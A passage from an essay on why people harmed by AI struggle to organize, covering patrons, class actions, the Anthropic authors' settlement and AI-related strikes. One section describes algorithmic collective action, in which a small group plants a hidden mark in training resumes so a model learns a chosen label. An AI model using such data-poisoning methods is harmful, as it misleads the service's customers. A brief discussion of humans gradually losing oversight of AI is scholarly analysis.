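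The public is in a similar position. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues point out in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* that AI may cost people jobs but may also create some and lower prices. As with sugar, these effects are hard to compare. The graduate sees a free chatbot every day but not the job that a firm decided not to advertise.

A group with mixed interests does better with a narrow demand. Many doctors would oppose a campaign to remove AI from hospitals. A campaign for an hour a week of unaided reading would not divide them, because a doctor can want that hour and still want the tool for the rest of the week. Narrow demands also suit correction by small steps.

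### The same loss can lead to different demands

People who agree that AI has harmed them may still disagree about what they have lost. Jacobs sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs. For about a third it was purpose, learning or contributing to society, for 26% it was pay and benefits, for 23% the company of other people, and for 17% recognition and prestige. These shares were similar for rich and poor, and for white-collar and blue-collar workers.

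Jacobs then asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to give up their jobs. Most said they would leave for their current salary or less, but one in five would stay even if offered 120% of it. A union of displaced workers might therefore split over a generous settlement. Members who worked for the pay could accept it, but those who worked for a sense of purpose would feel they had lost what they cared about. The question was hypothetical, though, and people may well answer differently when offered real money.

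Jacobs reviews research showing that workers exposed to automation have tended to move toward right-wing populist parties, including in countries with generous welfare. If displaced workers had lost only money, we would expect them to vote for parties that promise to redistribute it. One explanation is that they have also lost status, which a benefit payment does not restore.

Jacobs's results only partly fit this. In general, workers who valued their jobs for the money were the most negative about AI's political effects and the most in favor of redistribution. But when people expected AI to harm their own industry, political pessimism rose most steeply among those who valued purpose, company or status. The survey can't show that the expectation caused the pessimism, since gloomy people may expect the worst of both AI and politics.

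Anger of this kind is hard to use in Lindblom's process of correction. An official can respond to doctors who want an hour of unaided reading, but it is much less clear what she should do for people who feel the country no longer respects their work. They may change a government without telling it what to fix. People who expect to lose may also ask for less. Those who thought AI was more likely to automate their jobs would have given them up for a slightly smaller income, although Jacobs cautions that causation could run either way.

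### Comparing the losses

People who live near a data center are also harmed by AI, but they face almost none of these problems. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) gives several examples. In parts of London, where data centers compete for a limited electricity supply, developers have had to delay new housing. In Santiago, Chile, residents have fought over water. Users all over the world benefit from data centers, but the people harmed share a power grid or a river. They can see the building, they know who owns it, and they can meet nearby. The later test on American politics includes their votes.

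The scores below are judgments based on the evidence above, and those for voice are closer to guesses. A high score means the group has an advantage in organizing, except in the last column, where it means many members also gain from what harms them.

| Group | Stake per person | Visibility of the loss | Traceability to AI | Physical proximity | Mixed interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors losing skill | Low to medium | Low, unless someone tests them without the tool | Medium, since they know when the tool arrived | High, in a shared department | High |
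| Graduates losing relevance | High for those who lose a career, medium as a risk shared by all applicants | High | Low | Medium at university, low afterward | Medium |
| Citizens losing voice | Unknown, possibly very high | Very low | Very low | Low, since they are spread across the country | High |
| Neighbors of a data center | Medium | High | High | High | Low to medium, since some gain jobs or local tax revenue |

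## Step five: look for someone who will act on the group's behalf

A group can sometimes get what it needs without organizing. American car buyers never built a large lobby for safety, but the lawyer Ralph Nader published a book about dangerous cars in 1965, and Congress passed a car safety law the following year. For the doctors, graduates and citizens whom AI harms, this step means looking for an advocate like Nader, finding out who pays for the work, and asking whether the advocate wants what the group needs.

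### Organizers and the people who fund them

Olson's theory has trouble explaining why anyone would start a large group, since starting one demands more than any other contribution. In 1969, the political scientist Robert Salisbury suggested that organizers resemble people who start businesses. A political entrepreneur invests time and money in setting up a group, offers benefits to people who join, and gets something in return, such as a salary, a career or a platform for a cause. Sabatier notes that Salisbury followed Olson in treating material self-interest as the main motive. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* (1996) criticized most studies for still focusing on why people join groups and virtually ignoring the leaders.

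One of the ten million workers from step one might well start a campaign if running it paid her $80,000 a year. But $1 contributions from the other workers to fund her salary would be no easier to collect than before. She would probably do better to look for a patron, meaning a foundation, company, government or rich person that pays for a group's work on behalf of others.

Walker measured how much American groups depended on patrons. In 1980 and 1981, he sent questionnaires to 913 national associations concerned with public policy, leaving out unions and individual companies, and got 564 usable replies. About a fifth came from citizen groups, which were open to people of any occupation. The table compares citizen groups with groups whose members mostly worked in business.

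| | Business groups | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Received outside money to get started | 34% | 89% |
| Average share of revenue from dues | 77% | 36% |
| Average share of revenue from outside gifts and grants | 3% | 43% |

Rich individuals took the most risks in funding new groups. Among citizen groups founded after 1945, 68% had start-up money from individuals, 39% from foundations, 23% from other associations and 10% from government. Government usually funded groups later, once they had proved themselves. Selective incentives explained much less, since only about 15% of citizen groups offered their members insurance.

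Walker could survey only groups that still existed, so we can't tell from his figures how often a patron's money fails to produce a lasting group. But they do show that a few outsiders can fund a citizen group when most of its beneficiaries don't pay. Olson largely overlooked this solution to the problem he described.

Groups also often formed after the laws they defended, the reverse of what Truman expected. More than half of the 46 groups for older people in the survey began after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance program for the elderly. Medicare gave people something to defend. A public fund for workers displaced by AI might lead people to organize in the same way, but somebody would first have to get it passed without those groups' help.

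### When politicians have a reason to help

Politicians can be entrepreneurs too, and their chances of success depend on who would pay for their proposals. James Q. Wilson set out four patterns in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies of American regulatory programs. According to Contemporary Thinkers, he wanted to test economic theories he thought misguided, mainly the theory that industries capture the agencies that regulate them.

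| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | The sugar quota, or the $1 billion AI rule from step one |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | A levy on AI firms to pay for junior training posts |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | A dispute between AI firms and record companies over training data |
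| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | A general tax to pay for retraining |

In *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Gustavsson (1980) calls this approach marginalist because it classifies changes in policy by how they spread costs and benefits, so it fits well with Lindblom's small steps. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book, DeLong points out that Wilson admitted he had no particular system for choosing the agencies that serve as evidence for the approach.

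Many laws to protect people from AI would involve what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. The firms that would pay for the protections know it and will fight them, while most of the people who would benefit aren't following the issue. Olson's theory suggests such laws would rarely pass. Wilson thought they could pass if somebody roused the public, often by exposing a scandal or using a crisis.

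The Clean Air Act of 1970 is a good example, which Melnick describes in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998). Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading Democratic candidate for president, had taken up air pollution before it was a popular issue. President Nixon tried to preempt him by proposing national air quality standards. Muskie then wrote a stricter law requiring a 90% cut in emissions from new cars. The two men were competing for voters, most of whom didn't belong to any environmental group.

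Melnick argues that this kind of politics works best when the benefits are widespread and outsiders seem to bear the cost. Clean-air campaigners could tell voters that the car industry would pay. A levy on AI firms fits the same pattern, though users might suspect they would pay through higher prices.

Even a politician with no such ambitions may protect people who aren't watching. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators worry about what inattentive voters would think if somebody drew their attention to an issue. Wikisum's notes on Arnold list four things that make such attention more likely: a large effect, an early effect, an effect on people who live near each other, and an "instigator" who is good at complaining.

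Nader was Arnold's model instigator. As Melnick explains, Nader labeled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, without organizing consumers themselves. Reporters spread the labels, and candidates used them against sitting members. After this had worked a few times, the label alone was enough of a threat. Environmental groups copied the tactic by naming a "Dirty Dozen" of legislators with the worst records. Arnold's inattentive voters resemble Truman's potential groups, but Arnold's theory is easier to test because it specifies when the threat should be weak.

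It should be weakest when voters can't trace a loss to their representative. To punish her for it, they have to notice the loss, connect it to a government decision, and see what part she played. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* tested the idea with two survey experiments. Political elites responded to whether people could trace a policy or a problem back to them, but prospective voters responded to neither kind of traceability. Politicians may therefore fear a punishment that voters are unlikely to give, and this fear could still protect the public as long as politicians don't learn how unlikely the punishment is.

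Most losses from AI are hard to trace in this way. When an accounting firm stops hiring juniors, no legislator has voted for it. The graduate would have to blame her representative for failing to prevent it, which is a harder case to make in a campaign advertisement. A town council, by contrast, usually approves a data center in a recorded vote.

### Allies, and how rare they are

In *Strength in Numbers*, Trumbull (2012) argues that scholars influenced by Olson have underestimated diffuse interests. He thinks consumers' main difficulty is persuading legislators that their aims are more legitimate than industry's, rather than getting organized. They do this through "legitimacy coalitions", in which activists, regulators and parts of industry unite around a story about the public interest, such as wider access to goods or protection from harm. He uses these coalitions to explain why industry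 has been weaker than people think in European farm policy and American drug policy.

Such allies usually want something for themselves. In 1977, American environmentalists and eastern producers of high-sulfur coal together won a rule requiring power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke. The coal producers wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. Melnick cites research finding the rule worse for both the economy and the environment than the obvious alternatives. He also thinks business allies are usually the junior partners, because they seldom start such a policy and can't sustain it once public support fades.

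These cases show that diffuse interests can win, but writers who want to refute Olson have a reason to choose victories. In *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), the political scientists Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady counted the organizations active in Washington and found that roughly half represented business. Groups seeking broad public goods made up only a few percent, and organizations of poor people speaking for themselves barely existed. Citizen groups make up a much larger share of Walker's survey, partly because he left out individual companies.

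The number of organizations is the better guide to whether a harmed group will have anyone speaking for it, though it doesn't measure influence, since a single well-run group can sometimes beat a whole industry. Protest doesn't fill a gap in representation for long. In *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, Strolovitch observes that protest movements are hard to sustain and often give way to institutionalized advocacy.

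### What politicians have said about AI and work

Elected politicians are the most obvious stand-ins for people harmed by AI, since their job includes representing people who are absent. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 possibly relevant speeches. A language model then identified 5,317 that connected AI to work, and recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted to do about it. In a test on 538 speeches, the model's judgments of relevance matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

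The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in early 2026. Even then, fewer than one in 150 of all speeches was about AI and work.

More than half of the responses that speakers mentioned (55.2%) were to invest in AI or help people adopt it. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation only 2.3%. Politicians may say little about compensation because widespread job losses haven't happened yet, or because unemployment insurance already covers dismissed workers, though it often doesn't cover graduates who have never had a job.

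Parties split along ideological lines more than according to the interests of exposed workers. Among radical-left speakers who took a clear view, about nine in ten called AI a threat to work. Social democrats called it a threat about as often as an opportunity, and on balance favored adoption. Although the radical right appeals to workers exposed to automation, it joined the mainstream right in promoting AI. Some of these workers may therefore be electing politicians who want to speed up the change that threatens them.

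Parties in government were also somewhat keener on AI than parties in opposition. The study can't show that taking office makes a party keener, but a group relying on an opposition party should allow for that possibility.

Job loss and insecure incomes accounted for 53% of what speakers said about threats. Yet the largest topic within regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work and the media, at 36%, followed by safeguards against displacement at 27%. The use of algorithms to manage workers came last, at 13%. Chueri and Törnberg present these topic shares as exploratory. The emphasis on copyright fits Olson's theory, and one likely reason for it is that authors, musicians and publishers had associations and legal rights long before generative AI arrived.

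The study covers only speeches in parliamentary floor debates, mostly in lower houses, and not the laws that were passed. But if politicians reliably acted on behalf of unorganized workers, we would expect them to talk more about those workers' losses and less about the copyrights of people who already have representatives.

### Who challenges AI systems

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people took their complaints directly to those who build or use AI. The cases came from a database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports. Affected individuals usually acted after a personal loss. Unions, professional associations and groups of employees often acted before any harm occurred. Regulators sometimes joined in, and public-interest groups took on harms that were too diffuse or too legally uncertain for one person to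 pursue.

Whoever complained, the companies and public bodies tended to resist. Pi and colleagues identified six kinds of response:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading answer |
| Denying or playing down the harm | A manager at an American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
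| Restricting who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to it |
| Defending the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 "robust" |
| Keeping it secret | Idaho claimed that its formula for care budgets was a trade secret |
| Conceding a little, or late | Arkansas made exceptions for people who sued over cuts to their home care but resisted a wider audit |

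These tactics take up the other side's time and money, even when they fail. The British government withdrew the exam algorithm within days, because students could see exactly what it had done to them and teachers' grades were available instead. The dispute in Idaho has lasted fourteen years. The people whose care the state had cut won a court-ordered replacement for the formula in 2017, but the state still hadn't fully introduced the new one by 2026.

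Pi and colleagues found that people were more likely to get some remedy when they could document a harm and trace it to a particular decision. Harms that built up gradually or involved many companies seemed harder to contest. Because they chose well-publicized cases, we can't use their study to estimate how often challenges succeed. Their sample probably makes challenges look more common than they are, since cases in which nobody complained go unreported.

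Another weakness of regulators as stand-ins is that the people affected may be unable to enforce the regulators' duties. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied 49 documents on AI governance from 19 American states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom their AI systems may affect, but it included a disclaimer in the same document that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident whom an agency forgets to notify can't use the document to sue. Such protections are also easy to withdraw. In 2024, the federal government told its agencies to notify people about AI and let them opt out, but it dropped both requirements in April 2025.

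### How a class action gets round free riding

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same legal claim. An American class action that seeks money usually includes every member automatically unless they opt out. This reverses the problem Olson described, because a person who does nothing is part of the case. She also pays no dues, since the lawyers cover the costs and take their fee from the award if they win.

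Suppose that five AI firms had illegally taken $100 from each of ten million workers. No worker would pay for a lawsuit to recover $100. But a law firm might spend $10 million on a case with an even chance of winning the whole $1 billion. If it could expect a fifth of any award, its fee would average $100 million. That fee gives the law firm a large enough share of the gain to justify paying the whole cost, which no worker had in step one.

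The law firm will tend to stop work too soon, like one of the five equal firms in step one, because it pays for all of any extra work but keeps only a fifth of what that work adds to the award. It may therefore settle for less than the workers would want. This is partly why a judge has to approve both the settlement and the fee.

Automatic inclusion also doesn't guarantee payment. Members often have to file a claim, and in consumer cases most people usually don't.

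### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

In 2024, three writers sued the AI company Anthropic for copying books to train its models. The judge ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, which means it was legal without the writers' permission, but that fair use did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. He then let the writers represent the other copyright owners, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Pi and colleagues report that the settlement also required the destruction of the pirated datasets.

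The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. In an American class action, class members are then told about the deal and can file a claim, object or opt out. After that, the judge decides whether to give final approval and how much the lawyers should get.

This harm was unusually easy to prove. The pirated files could be matched to a list of books, and one rich company, Anthropic, had downloaded them. The owners also didn't have to prove what they lost, because copyright law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For half a million books, the maximum would have been about $75 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle.

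But the money was for piracy, and many writers are more worried about competition from AI. Under the settlement, losing readers to machine-written books doesn't change what a novelist receives. A translator who has lost her commissions to AI gets nothing unless she owns rights in one of the pirated books. On this judge's reasoning, a company that buys its books can train on them without paying the authors anything more.

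### Why lost skill or voice would be hard to take to court

The hospital doctor would struggle to find someone to sue. One company made the AI tool, the hospital bought it, and she chose to rely on it. No general law gives her a right to keep up her skill at reading scans. The evidence on deskilling is also disputed, and some doctors may not have lost any skill. A judge might well conclude that the doctors' situations differ too much to be heard in one case.

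A patient could sue over a growth that her doctor missed. She would be seeking compensation for herself, but if enough patients sued, hospitals or their insurers might start requiring unaided practice. The patients would then have acted on the doctors' behalf without meaning to.

Firms are generally free to stop hiring juniors, and the accounting graduate couldn't prove that she missed out on a job because of AI rather than ordinary competition. The closest existing case is a lawsuit by job applicants who allege that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software to employers, so discrimination law didn't apply to it. The court rejected that argument, but the case is unresolved.

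Even a victory over Workday might not help the graduate, because software that replaces everybody equally doesn't discriminate. The lawsuit is also a collective action, which people normally have to sign up to join, so it lacks the automatic inclusion that makes class actions so useful.

Citizens who lose political voice have the weakest legal case. American federal courts require a concrete injury and generally refuse to hear complaints that everyone shares equally, even when the total loss is enormous, as it would be here. The bus driver has no legal right to influence officials, or even to get a reply from them.

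Companies can also keep disputes out of court. Many contracts require individual arbitration, where a private arbitrator hears one person's claim at a time. The Supreme Court upheld such terms for consumers in 2011 and for employees in 2018.

### Whom the stand-ins answer to

Stand-ins solve the free-rider problem because they don't depend on the people they help. For the same reason, those people usually can't dismiss them or change their priorities.

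Groups with patrons have to keep the patrons happy. Walker gives the example of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group of the 1960s. It grew to more than 20,000 dues-paying members, but its main income was a series of grants from the United Auto Workers union. When it became too extreme for the union, the grants stopped and the group's central organization collapsed almost immediately, because members' dues were not enough to sustain it.

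Most patrons never have to make such a threat, because they choose groups that already agree with them. In Walker's survey, 46% of the groups with government money wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21% of the others. An AI company may choose its causes in the same way. Public First, a political group that campaigns for AI regulation, has taken money from Anthropic; what that meant in practice is covered in the later test on American politics. A company might sincerely support safety rules for its whole industry, but it is unlikely to pay for a campaign to make firms hire more people and use less of its product.

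Lawyers need a claim they can prove, politicians need an issue that voters will notice, and campaigners need publicity. These needs favor harms that are easy to show. An environmental lawyer quoted by Melnick said, "When the media pays attention, we win". Melnick adds that getting attention often meant oversimplifying the issue or exaggerating the risk. Survivors of harassment with AI-generated fake sexual images helped win a federal law against these deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, and they deserved to win it. A slow decline in doctors' ability to read scans may eventually harm more people, but it gives campaigners no victim to bring before a committee.

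If stand-ins for the victims do most of the complaining about AI, correction by small steps will probably be uneven. Governments will fix vivid and provable harms fairly quickly, while gradual harms build up. There is no reason to expect the most visible harms to be the most serious.

The law can change which harms are worth a lawyer's time. Melnick notes that American environmental statutes let groups recover their legal fees from the other side when they win, and that some groups used the fees from one case to pay for the next. Lawmakers could do the same for AI. If a hospital had to give doctors an hour a week of unaided reading and owed each of them a fixed sum each time it didn't, the doctors would need only the work schedule to prove their case, not evidence that they had lost any skill. A law firm could then sue on behalf of all of them.

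The doctors' association might be able to get such a law passed. The graduates would need a politician or a foundation to ask for one on their behalf, and it would have to require something equally easy to check, such as a minimum number of junior posts at large firms. For citizens losing their voice, it is hard even to say what the fixed sum would be for.

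## Step six: ask what the group can withhold once organized

A group's leverage is what it can withhold that others need, such as labor, votes, data or consent. In Lindblom's mutual adjustment, groups take account of one another because each can make trouble for the rest. An association could sign up every doctor in the country and still get nothing from hospitals that no longer needed doctors. This step therefore means working out what a group harmed by AI could withhold, how much that would hurt the other side, and how long the other side will go on needing it.

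### Why institutions serve people at all

People steer institutions on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also steer them without trying, because institutions can't run without human work, taxes and cooperation. So whoever is in charge has to keep people fairly healthy, educated and content, whether or not anyone demands it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering and is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it.

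In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labor for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms make what ordinary people want because ordinary people have wages to spend. Governments tax those wages and have also needed soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite research linking the spread of public schooling and political rights to states' need for skilled workers and motivated armies.

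Each of these reasons weakens if AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and runs the security services. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or similar sources. It collects little tax from its citizens and can use the income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Unions would also lose leverage, because employers could use machines to keep operating during a strike.

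If a government paid everyone an income from AI profits, people would stay fed, but they would depend on the state for money and wouldn't regain the leverage they had when the state depended on them.

### What critics reply

Votes don't depend on having a job. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that political influence follows economic usefulness. It isn't decisive, because pensioners live in states that still need workers, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Norway also fits the idea poorly, since it has a large oil income and remains democratic. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

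Property rights could also outlast labor as a source of leverage. People who own shares in AI companies might get richer as wages fell, and they could spend some of the money on politics. This helps only those who own something, and the state has to enforce their ownership. Someone who lives entirely on dividends has more to fear from a government that changes the rules than a worker does, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

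*Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises a broader objection. It doubts that humans were ever in control, and expects cheap copies of AI models to spread ownership widely enough for owners to check one another. An individual has almost no bargaining power when society unites against him, but that rarely happens. The post also finds no argument in the paper it criticizes that AI systems would collude against humans, and considers Chinese and American systems especially unlikely to do so.

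But Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that the shift requires no coordinated scheme by AI systems, since firms and governments each gain by replacing people. Olson's farmers lower the price of their own crop in much the same way, because each gains by growing more.

The objection weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose influence more. Kulveit and colleagues describe how owners and officials might also lose influence by handing decisions to systems that are too fast and complex to oversee. They don't show that this is likely, and people with that much power have good reason to prevent it. But it hardly matters to the accounting graduate whether a few thousand owners keep their influence, because if she loses hers, she still can't make anyone bargain with her.

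### Four strikes over AI and automation

Some American workers have already used their leverage in disputes over AI or automation.

| Group | Workers covered | Length of strike | What they withheld | Current contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and TV writers, 2023 | About 11,500 | 148 days | Scripts | May 2030 |
| Film and TV actors, 2023 | About 160,000 | 118 days | Performances and publicity | June 2030 |
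| Video game performers, 2024–25 | About 2,500 | 320 days | Voices and recorded movement | 2028 |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2024 | About 45,000 | 3 days | Loading and unloading ships | September 2030 |

The dockworkers had the strongest position. They closed ports from Maine to Texas that handle roughly half of the country's container trade, and within three days employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years. The two sides postponed the automation dispute and settled it in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and allows partly automated equipment only with job protections. The union also had public support from an unusual ally, Donald Trump, who was then president-elect.

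The video game performers seem to have had the weakest position. Michigan Public (2025) reported that their strike temporarily halted much of the work on games, but the companies held out for most of a year. Fuster (2025) reported in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike* that the president of SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and other performers, described three years of hard bargaining. Strike length is only a rough guide to leverage, because the strikes also concerned pay and other matters.

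The actors' experience shows why consent gives one person little leverage. Under their 2023 contract, a studio needed an actor's consent to use a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of the actor's face or voice. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) adds that the studio would usually have to pay again. But when members asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who withheld consent, SAG-AFTRA told them the short answer was yes.

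The 2023 terms also let studios use a replica during a strike if the actor had agreed to it beforehand, within the limits of that agreement. SAG-AFTRA assured members that this wouldn't weaken a strike, but it has since worked to restrict such use. Comics Beat reports that the video game contract lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Under the 2026 film and television contract, studios can't use a replica during a strike if they would need consent for it and the performer could have refused the work. These clauses may matter more than the pay rates for replicas, because they protect the union's ability to strike.

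A credible threat to strike can work without a strike. Neither the Hollywood writers' union nor the actors' union had to strike again in 2026, when both sides remembered the losses of 2023. Fortune (2026) contrasted the writers' surprise deal, reached within weeks, with the long dispute of 2023. *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reported that an actors' walkout never seemed likely, and that more than 90% of those voting approved the contract, on a turnout of about 19%.

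But the gains on AI were modest. WGA, the writers' union, kept its 2023 protections, such as the rule that studios can't force writers to use AI tools. It also gained the right to be notified when a company licenses writers' work to train commercial generative AI, and to a discussion if it asks for one. RedShark News suggests that the writers gave up stronger AI terms in exchange for a $321 million rescue of their health fund. That is plausible, though the union says in its summary that only $280 million of this is new money from the companies.

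Observers had expected the actors to demand that studios pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer, a character that generative AI creates without copying an identifiable actor. People in the industry called this payment the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios refused to consider it.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes what the actors got instead. Studios say they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". Before using one, they must notify the union and bargain, and an arbitrator can award damages above what a human actor would have earned. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to. The union's chief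 negotiator expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month. That delay would disrupt a tight shooting schedule but might not deter a studio that could save millions.

### Whether the leverage would survive better AI

In an invented example, a strike costs the studios $10 million a day, and the union's terms would cost them $600 million over the life of the contract. The studios would therefore rather concede than endure a strike of more than 60 days. If the strikers can live on their savings for 100 days, the union should win. The table shows what happens when AI can make up for part of the lost output.

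| Share of the loss that AI prevents | Daily cost of the strike | Days the studios can hold out |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 60 |
| 20% | $8 million | 75 |
| 40% | $6 million | 100 |
| 60% | $4 million | 150 |
| 80% | $2 million | 300 |

The studios gain the advantage once AI prevents more than 40% of the loss, so the union can lose its leverage while people still do most of the work.

The calculation assumes that AI can replace the strikers' work bit by bit. If every film needs some human contribution that AI can't supply, a strike still costs the full $10 million a day, however much of the remaining work AI does. Workers who provide that contribution may gain power for a while, because fewer of them can stop the same output. One crane operator who oversees several machines can hold up more cargo than one who drives a single crane.

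Some leverage depends more on law than on skill. American copyright law requires a human author, so a studio that replaced all its writers with AI might not own the script. A law that requires a doctor to sign every scan report gives doctors similar leverage, until hospitals persuade the legislature to change it.

The engineers who build AI may have the most to withhold. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) attributes their bargaining power to strong demand for scarce skills. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Reis acknowledges that such resistance seems to have weakened since. Engineers also may not support people whose jobs AI replaces, and better AI could make engineers' skills less scarce.

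### Changing the data that people supply

People with no job to walk out of may still supply data that a company needs. In algorithmic collective action, a group agrees to change its data so that the company's AI learns something the group wants it to. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large the group has to be.

Suppose a website for freelancers trains a model to read resumes and tag them with skills. A fraction α of the freelancers put a rare, harmless mark in their resumes, such as an unusual character, and label those resumes with a skill they have chosen. The plan succeeds to the extent that the trained model gives the chosen label to any resume with the mark. If S is the share of marked resumes that get it, and the model fits its training data perfectly, then

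S ≥ 1 − Δξ(1 − α)/α

Here ξ is the share of ordinary resumes that already contain the mark. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the existing data favor some other label for marked resumes. The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a target S, and rearranging the formula shows that it is no more than

Δξ/(1 − S + Δξ)

In the hardest case, where Δ is 1, about 1% of freelancers are enough to reach a target of 90% if one ordinary resume in 1,000 already has the mark. If only one in 100,000 has it, about one freelancer in 10,000 is enough.

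Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 real resumes, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag ten computing skills. For near-perfect success, the group needed to alter fewer than 100 resumes when it could change both the text and the labels, and a few hundred when it could change only the text. Better-trained models required fewer altered resumes, so this form of leverage might not weaken as AI improves.

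The result shows that a tiny share of a large group can change what a model does, which is much better than we would expect from Olson. The group wins only a label, though. A freelancer may appear in more searches, but the website doesn't have to lower its fees, and a false label misleads its customers. The company could also search for odd marks and delete them, or ban the people who used them.

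Coordination is also difficult. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that errors in carrying out the plan can weaken it, so a small, careful group may do better than a large, sloppy one. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that real groups are fragmented, and they analyze several groups acting on one model without full knowledge of each other. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) lists free riding among the remaining problems. In the resume example, anyone who learns of the mark can use it later without having helped to plant it. Keeping the mark secret would turn it into a selective incentive, but that would be hard with thousands of freelancers involved.

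### Bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people who produce information negotiate with AI companies as a group. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price toward zero, and people trade their data for online services in billions of small exchanges. An organization representing many journalists or researchers could withhold their information until companies agree to pay for it, limit how they use it, and report regularly.

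They think antitrust law may be the most basic obstacle, because sellers who agree on terms can look like a cartel. They want regulators to state that such bargaining is legal. To judge an offer, the sellers would also need a reasonable estimate of what their data add to a model.

This runs into the farmers' problem again, because if most journalists hold out for a higher price, each of them can gain by selling separately. AI companies have also already copied much of the public web, and the judge in the authors' case against Anthropic ruled that training on books could be fair use. In 2026, even the Hollywood unions, which are about as well organized as any producers of information, won only notice and discussion of training licenses, with no guaranteed payment.

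The proposal looks more promising for information that isn't public yet. A company improving a tool for reading scans may need new scans that doctors have labeled. If a doctors' association controlled those labels, it could exchange them for an hour a week in which doctors read scans without the tool. For now, the hospital is more likely to control the labels, so the doctors would first have to bargain with it.

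### Whether AI makes organizing cheaper

AI tools can find people with a shared problem, translate messages, summarize a draft law and answer members' questions at night. This cuts communication costs, which Olson counted among the reasons large groups fail. It doesn't reduce free riding, because a worker who can join a campaign in ten seconds still gains by letting others pay.

Cheaper campaigns would nonetheless help some groups a great deal. The table shows how many people would have to split the cost for each to come out ahead if AI let organizers get the same result as the $10 million campaign from step one for less.

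| Cost of the same campaign | Graduates with $500,000 at stake | Workers with $100 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 201 | 1,000,001 |
| $1 million | 21 | 100,001 |
| $100,000 | 3 | 10,001 |
| $40,000 | 1 | 4,001 |

Three graduates could quickly agree on a plan if they had the money. The workers would remain a latent group even if AI cut the cost by more than 99%.

The table also assumes that only the harmed group gets the new tools. The five AI firms can use them to draft amendments, target voters and answer every argument, and they already have the staff and money to direct the work. If both sides become ten times as productive, the odds may barely change.

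Messages that take little effort to send may also lose their influence. A handwritten letter gets a legislator's attention partly because somebody took the trouble to write it. In 2017, before ChatGPT, the American telecommunications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Officials who can't tell real letters from generated ones may ignore both, which would hurt groups with few other ways to apply pressure, such as strikes or crowded meetings, which are harder to fake.

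Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states could use AI to shape opinion and to predict and shut down protests. Organizing would then become harder even as sending messages became easier.

### The timing problem

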